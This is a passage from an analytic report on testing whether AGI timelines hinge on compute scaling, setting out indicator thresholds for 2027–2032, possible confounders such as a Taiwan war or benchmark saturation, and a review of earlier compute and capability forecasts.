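Premise 3 will probably pass the test, but that will be only weak evidence for it. If the computing power of the chips sold each year keeps growing 2.5x a year through 2032, and price-performance improves 1.49x a year, spending must grow 1.7x a year. That would take it from about 1% of world GDP now to nearly a fifth by 2032.

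How far growth falls would be more informative. If it falls only to 2x a year, spending in 2032 would be about 5% of world GDP, which is huge but conceivable. Progress in the early 2030s would then be much more like progress in the late 2020s than the argument implies.

At least one of premises 4 and 5 is wrong if growth in training compute slows sharply and AI capabilities keep improving at the old pace for three years or more. Premise 4 is more likely to be the wrong one, because something other than compute growth, such as AI doing AI research, would then be sustaining progress. If compute grew only 1.4x a year, algorithms would have to improve 8.6x a year instead of 3x to keep effective compute growing 12x a year.

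Premise 5 is hard to test separately. Researchers infer algorithmic efficiency from performance, so an unexplained improvement in performance is counted as growth in effective compute. A discovery made with little compute would be a better test. If a small company like Sutton's Oak Lab solved continual learning on a modest budget in 2033, and AGI followed soon afterwards, the speed of scaling would clearly not have determined when AGI arrived.

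Progress in capabilities could also slow while compute is still growing several-fold a year. That would mean the chance of AGI this decade was lower than the argument implies. The coming limits on compute would then matter less, because extra compute would already be producing little improvement.

The argument gains support if growth in compute slows, progress in capabilities slows a year or more later, and AGI still hasn't arrived. AGI could still arrive the following year, since the annual chance would be lower but above zero.

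### A timetable for 2027 to 2032

Steve Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, from early 2025, lists signs that would distinguish a fast path to AGI from a slow one. On the fast path, spending on data centres would keep rising geometrically, people would use AI agents for increasingly long tasks, and researchers would make at least one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning training. Newman expected major progress on many of these signs in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026.

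Spending and agents have met that standard. In Newman's slow scenario, people would still be promising "the year of the agent" well after 2030, but coding agents became extremely useful to many software engineers by early 2026. Continual learning, which Newman thought was probably necessary, has not arrived.

Newman thought the most important sign was how much AI speeds up AI research, and he doubted that outsiders could see it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published estimates, but they choose what to measure and could stop publishing at any time. Most of the other signs on his list are matters of judgement, but a test of the argument needs numbers, with dates set in advance.

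Epoch AI expects that leading companies could keep increasing training compute 5x a year for one or two years after growth in their total compute slows. Algorithmic progress may then take another year or two to halve. So if growth in total compute slows in 2029, progress in capabilities might not visibly slow until 2031 or later. The three-year test of premises 4 and 5 should start when growth in training compute slows. If that happens in 2031, the result won't be known until 2034.

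The thresholds below are this report's own, because no source sets any for testing the argument. Two of them use published projections as benchmarks. Epoch AI projects a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, and 80,000 Hours, by extending the recent trend, projects that AI will be able to do month-long tasks in 2028.

| By the end of | What to measure | Result that fits the argument | Result that counts against it | Who publishes it |
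|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | EUV lithography machines that ASML plans to make in 2030 | Under 150: chip supply will hold growth to about 1.6x | Over 600: growth of 2.5x is possible (premise 3) | ASML |
| 2028 | AI capital spending divided by OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue | Above 8: spending depends on investors' patience and could stall | Below 4: revenue could pay for more growth (premise 3) | Company accounts, You and Bye |
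| 2028 | Time horizon at 80% reliability | About a month of work: progress is fast while compute grows fast | Under 40 hours: progress slowed before compute did (premise 5) | METR |
| 2029 | AI's share of the most advanced chip capacity | Over 80%: little is left to take from phones and computers | Under 60%, with AI chip output still doubling: factories are expanding unexpectedly fast (premise 3) | TSMC, SemiAnalysis |
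| 2030 | Largest training run | About 10²⁹ FLOP: fast growth lasted the decade | Under 10²⁸ FLOP: the fast period ended early (premise 2) | Epoch AI |
| 2031 | Power drawn by AI chips installed that year | Under 120 GW: the stock grows about 1.7x | Over 350 GW: it grows 2.5x (premise 3) | Epoch AI, IEA |
| 2032 | Growth in the compute stock in both 2031 and 2032 | 1.7x a year or less | 2.5x a year or more (premise 3) | Epoch AI |
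| 2032 | Largest training run compared with 2030's | Less than 3 times as large | At least 10 times as large (premise 3) | Epoch AI |
| 2032 | Gain on the Capabilities Index since the end of 2029, if training compute slowed by then | Under 21 points | Over 36 points (premise 4 or 5) | Epoch AI |

Results between the two thresholds suggest a gradual slowdown. In that case, the window would be longer, and the annual chance of AGI would fall later or by less than the argument implies.

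The lithography and power thresholds both assume that chips improve by 30% a year. The lithography threshold also assumes that AI's share of the machines stays the same, and the power threshold assumes that AI chips draw about 375 GW at the end of 2030, as Dylan Patel's forecast of chip supply implies. Lithography plans can provide the earliest evidence, because new factories take two to three years to build. If, by the end of 2027, ASML has no plans to make several hundred machines a year, a boom in chip production in 2030 is very unlikely.

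80,000 Hours puts the time horizon of the best models at three hours in September 2026. At the recent pace, it would reach a month of work in August 2028. At the pace before 2024, it would reach about 43 hours by the end of 2028. A time horizon under 40 hours then would mean that progress had lost all of its recent acceleration while compute was still growing fast.

The Capabilities Index has been rising 14 points a year, or 42 over three years. If its growth slowed in proportion to growth in effective compute, it would eventually rise only about four points a year, or about 12 over three years. The threshold is set higher, at 21 points, because the index would take time to slow that much.

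#### Where the indicators stand now

Growth in AI computing capacity shows no clear slowdown yet. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems was growing 2.5x a year. About half of that growth came from more chips and half from better chips. Each year, hardware costs rose 1.9x and power use doubled. Growth at the largest sites has since sped up. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year.

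Chip sales are a more ambiguous signal. According to Epoch AI, growth in the computing power added each quarter fell from about 6x a year in 2023 to 2.5x from 2024 onwards. Hints of a further slowdown are not statistically significant. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next chip, Rubin, by the end of July 2026, so any slowdown may reflect a gap between chip generations. One or two weak quarters are poor evidence that the scaling window is closing.

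AI capital spending is still far higher than the leading developers' revenue. Epoch AI estimates that this spending is close to $1 trillion a year. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue grew from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Spending is therefore nearly 10 times revenue. If spending doubles each year and revenue triples, the ratio will fall to just over 4 at the end of 2028. The ratio's trend matters more than its level, because it leaves out what Google, Meta and others earn from their own AI.

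Anthropic's own compute bill looks much more affordable. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that it was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The third-quarter bill was a little under 60% of the company's revenue.

The largest training run is the hardest indicator to observe. Epoch AI has listed xAI's Grok 4, released in mid-2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers may have done larger runs without disclosing the compute. Outsiders can estimate an upper limit from the hardware, but Epoch AI's data-centre explorer covers only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, across 86 sites.

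### What could confuse the results

**War over Taiwan.** In February 2025, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a Chinese invasion before 2030 at 25%. 80,000 Hours expects an invasion would destroy most of TSMC's factories and stop the supply of AI chips. Developers could keep using the chips they had, and new American factories might restore some supply within a couple of years. War might also lead governments to invest heavily in AI.

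Compute growth would then stop for a reason unrelated to premise 3. However, the sudden stop in the supply of new chips would be an unusually clean test of premises 4 and 5. If AI kept improving at the old pace for three years, growth in compute could hardly have caused the improvement. If chip production later recovered quickly, the annual chance of AGI could rise again, giving the distribution a second peak.

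A recession could lead investors to cut AI budgets in 2028 and restore them in 2031. This would look like the predicted slowdown, but it would be temporary. Rental prices for chips help to distinguish the two. If growth slows while rental prices are rising, AI companies want more chips than factories can make. If prices are falling, buyers are short of money or have lost interest.

Tokens are currently in short supply. Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for them appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

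Governments or companies could deliberately pause the training of larger models even though the chips are available. If AGI then failed to arrive by 2030, that would not be evidence of how likely it would have been without the pause. Developers could also keep training but delay their releases, so that public tests would show a slowdown that had not happened inside the companies. The simplest remedy is to exclude any years in which a pause is in force when testing the argument.

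Once a model scores 98% on a test, the next model can't score much higher, however capable it is. AI saturated the hardest tier of FrontierMath in just over a year. METR can't write longer tasks quickly enough, so the best models have also gone past the top of its original scale at 50% reliability. The table therefore uses the 80% horizon, but tasks long enough to measure that could also run out before 2028.

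The Capabilities Index partly avoids this problem by combining many tests. But Epoch AI changed the statistical method in November 2026 and may do so again, so researchers should recalculate old scores before comparing them with new ones. A single strong model can also distort the trend over one year. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart.

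Counting operations per second can miss improvements in hardware, because AI agents also depend on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data. Over one year, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6x, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. If growth in raw compute slows but memory and data exchange keep improving, developers could run many more AI researchers than the compute figures suggest. The argument's numbers are in operations, so the main test should be too, but a result in the argument's favour would be weaker evidence if there were a large gap between the two measures.

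Newman defines AGI as AI that can replace people cost-effectively in more than 95% of economic activity, which is a much stricter standard than being able to do almost all cognitive tasks. If AI met the looser standard in 2029 and the stricter one in 2036, both sides could claim to have been right. Supporters could also save the argument from being refuted by calling the best system of 2029 AGI. Forecasters can prevent this by writing down their definition now and naming somebody else to judge whether it has been met.

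### How earlier forecasts have done

People have predicted the end of fast compute growth before. In 2018 OpenAI found that the compute used by the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012, or more than 11x a year. Ryan Carey argued that this trend would hit physical and financial limits within the decade. AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* concluded that AI progress would probably slow "pretty soon" and that the results by then would be disappointing.

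The most detailed of these forecasts was *AI and Compute*, which Lohn and Musser published at Georgetown's CSET in January 2022. It extended OpenAI's trend and calculated what each training run would cost at cloud prices. A run on the trend would have cost $450 million at the end of 2021, about $13 billion by May 2023 (as much as the search for the Higgs boson), and more than the GDP of the United States by June 2026.

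Even if the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost of training the largest model would pass American GDP by May 2027. Supply would run out sooner, because by the end of 2025 a single model would need every AI chip in every cloud data centre for three years. Lohn and Musser concluded that the growth trend in training compute would break within two to three years at the latest, and perhaps already had. They expected growth to slow rather than end abruptly.

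OpenAI's trend did break. Had it continued, the largest training run of mid-2025 would have been nearly a thousand times larger than Grok 4's. But the break mattered much less than Lohn and Musser expected. They thought AI progress would come to depend more on better algorithms and specific applications than on scaling up, and advised governments to prioritize talented researchers over computing power. Instead, compute growth slowed to about 5x a year, which was still enough for each generation of models to use far more compute than the last.

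The drop from 11x to 5x a year is only about a third when measured in orders of magnitude. Growth could likewise slow on schedule, from 5x to 3x a year, with little effect on the annual chance of AGI. A test therefore has to specify how far growth must fall.

The slowdown had also begun before CSET published its forecast. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* points out that the largest training run grew by less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the previous three years. Anyone watching only that number would have concluded that the scale-up was over.

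The table's rule for 2032 requires the largest run to be less than three times the size of 2030's. Applied to those years, the same rule would have given a false confirmation, because money and chips were nowhere near their limits. The test should therefore also require slow growth in the compute stock and in spending.

Forecasters who extended the trends have done better. In June 2025 one reader checked Aschenbrenner's projections against public data and found that compute, algorithmic efficiency and improvements made after training were each roughly on his path of half an order of magnitude a year, though the estimates for the last two were very uncertain. Investment, chip production and electricity use were also on course.

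The two indicators that seemed to lag have since improved. At first, the reader could confirm clusters of only 100,000 to 150,000 chips, where Aschenbrenner's path implied about 300,000. Epoch AI's later data show a site that reached the equivalent of 300,000 of the same chips that same month, although its size doesn't prove that anyone used all of it for one training run. Revenue also looked several months late. Aschenbrenner's path put it above $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic passed that level that summer, though only when their revenue is combined. Incomplete data alone can make early judgments of these indicators wrong.

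Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What the leaders said would take six months usually took between six and 18.

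The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than a thousand AI researchers when AI would solve an important open problem, such as a Millennium problem. Their median answer was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He also predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but it had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

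Todd gives two reasons for his forecasting mistakes. He wasn't sure the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly low scores can rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%.

Although other forecasts of his were too low, his forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue by the end of 2026 now looks too high, and he was right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. The AI 2027 scenario, which many readers thought extreme, has proved to be among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70–90% of the pace it predicted.

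This record should make supporters of the argument less sure of its dates. Past forecasters expected compute growth to fade too soon and underestimated what AI would achieve while that growth lasted. But these errors are far from independent, because nearly all of them come from a single boom. Extending the trend has worked better than expecting a slowdown, and that will stay true until the year the trend breaks. The record is therefore much better evidence of how fast AI will improve before the slowdown than of when the slowdown will come.
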